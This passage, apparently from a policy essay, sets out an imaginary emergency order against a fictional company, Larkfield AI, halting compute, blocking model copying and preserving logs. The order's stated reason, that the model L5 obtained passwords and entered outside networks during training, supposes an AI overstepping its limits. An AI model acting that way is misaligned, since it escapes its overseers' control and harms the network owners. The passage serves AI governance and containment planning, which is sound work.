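A narrow order can also turn into a broad one if nobody can carry it out as written, as happened in June. To avoid this, the authority should ask the company and its providers beforehand which models, customers and machines they can separate. The order should also state what to do if the separation fails, so that an engineer does not have to decide alone.

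### A specimen order

Larkfield AI, its suppliers and the emergency law behind this order are imaginary. The company has 100,000 accelerators. Northcloud supplies 50,000, which are training a new model called L5. Southcloud supplies 30,000, of which 20,000 serve an older model, L4, to the public and 10,000 are used for research. Larkfield owns the remaining 20,000, at a site called Mill Road.

If everyone met the deadlines, the machines that had to stop would do about 55,000 accelerator-hours of work after the order, compared with 7.67 million for a company of the same size in the earlier example of a slow freeze. Most of the reduction comes from closing the owned site within an hour, which depends on Larkfield's cooperation.

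**Emergency compute order 001: Larkfield AI**

*Issued Friday, 6:00 pm. Expires Monday, 6:00 pm, unless a judge extends it.*

1. **Reason.** During training, L5 obtained passwords and entered two outside computer networks. Larkfield and the duty judge receive the evidence with this order, except for classified parts, which Larkfield's cleared lawyer may read.
2. **Authenticity.** Two officials have signed this order. Each recipient must check both signatures and ring the number on the register before acting.
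3. **By 6:15 pm, all sites.** Northcloud, Southcloud and Larkfield must block copying of L5, including between sites. They must turn off automatic deletion and prevent anyone from erasing models, checkpoints or logs.
4. **By 6:30 pm, Northcloud.** Save a checkpoint if this takes less than ten minutes, then stop the L5 training machines. If Northcloud cannot identify them, it must stop all 50,000 accelerators.
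5. **By 7:00 pm, Southcloud.** Stop the 10,000 research accelerators. Leave the 20,000 that serve L4 running.
6. **By 7:00 pm, Larkfield.** Stop all accelerators at Mill Road, but keep storage, cooling and fire protection on. Admit the government's inspector. If Larkfield refuses, officials will ask the duty judge for an order to enter and disconnect the machines.
7. **Exemptions.** Hospitals, cyber defenders and other customers may keep using L4. Two named safety testers may examine L5 on 64 accelerators with no outside connection. Larkfield may pay its staff, suppliers and lawyers.
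8. **Proof.** Each recipient must report within 15 minutes of finishing. The inspector will check power use at Mill Road, and both providers must send power and network readings every hour.
9. **Review.** The duty judge will hear Larkfield by 6:00 pm on Saturday. The order stays in force until the judge changes it.
10. **Release.** When the order ends, Northcloud and Southcloud must restore storage first, then networks, then machines. Nobody may delete the preserved data for another 90 days without the judge's permission.
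11. **Costs.** The government will pay the providers' costs. It will also pay for Larkfield's idle machines if the judge finds that the order had no proper basis. Nobody is liable for obeying this order in good faith.
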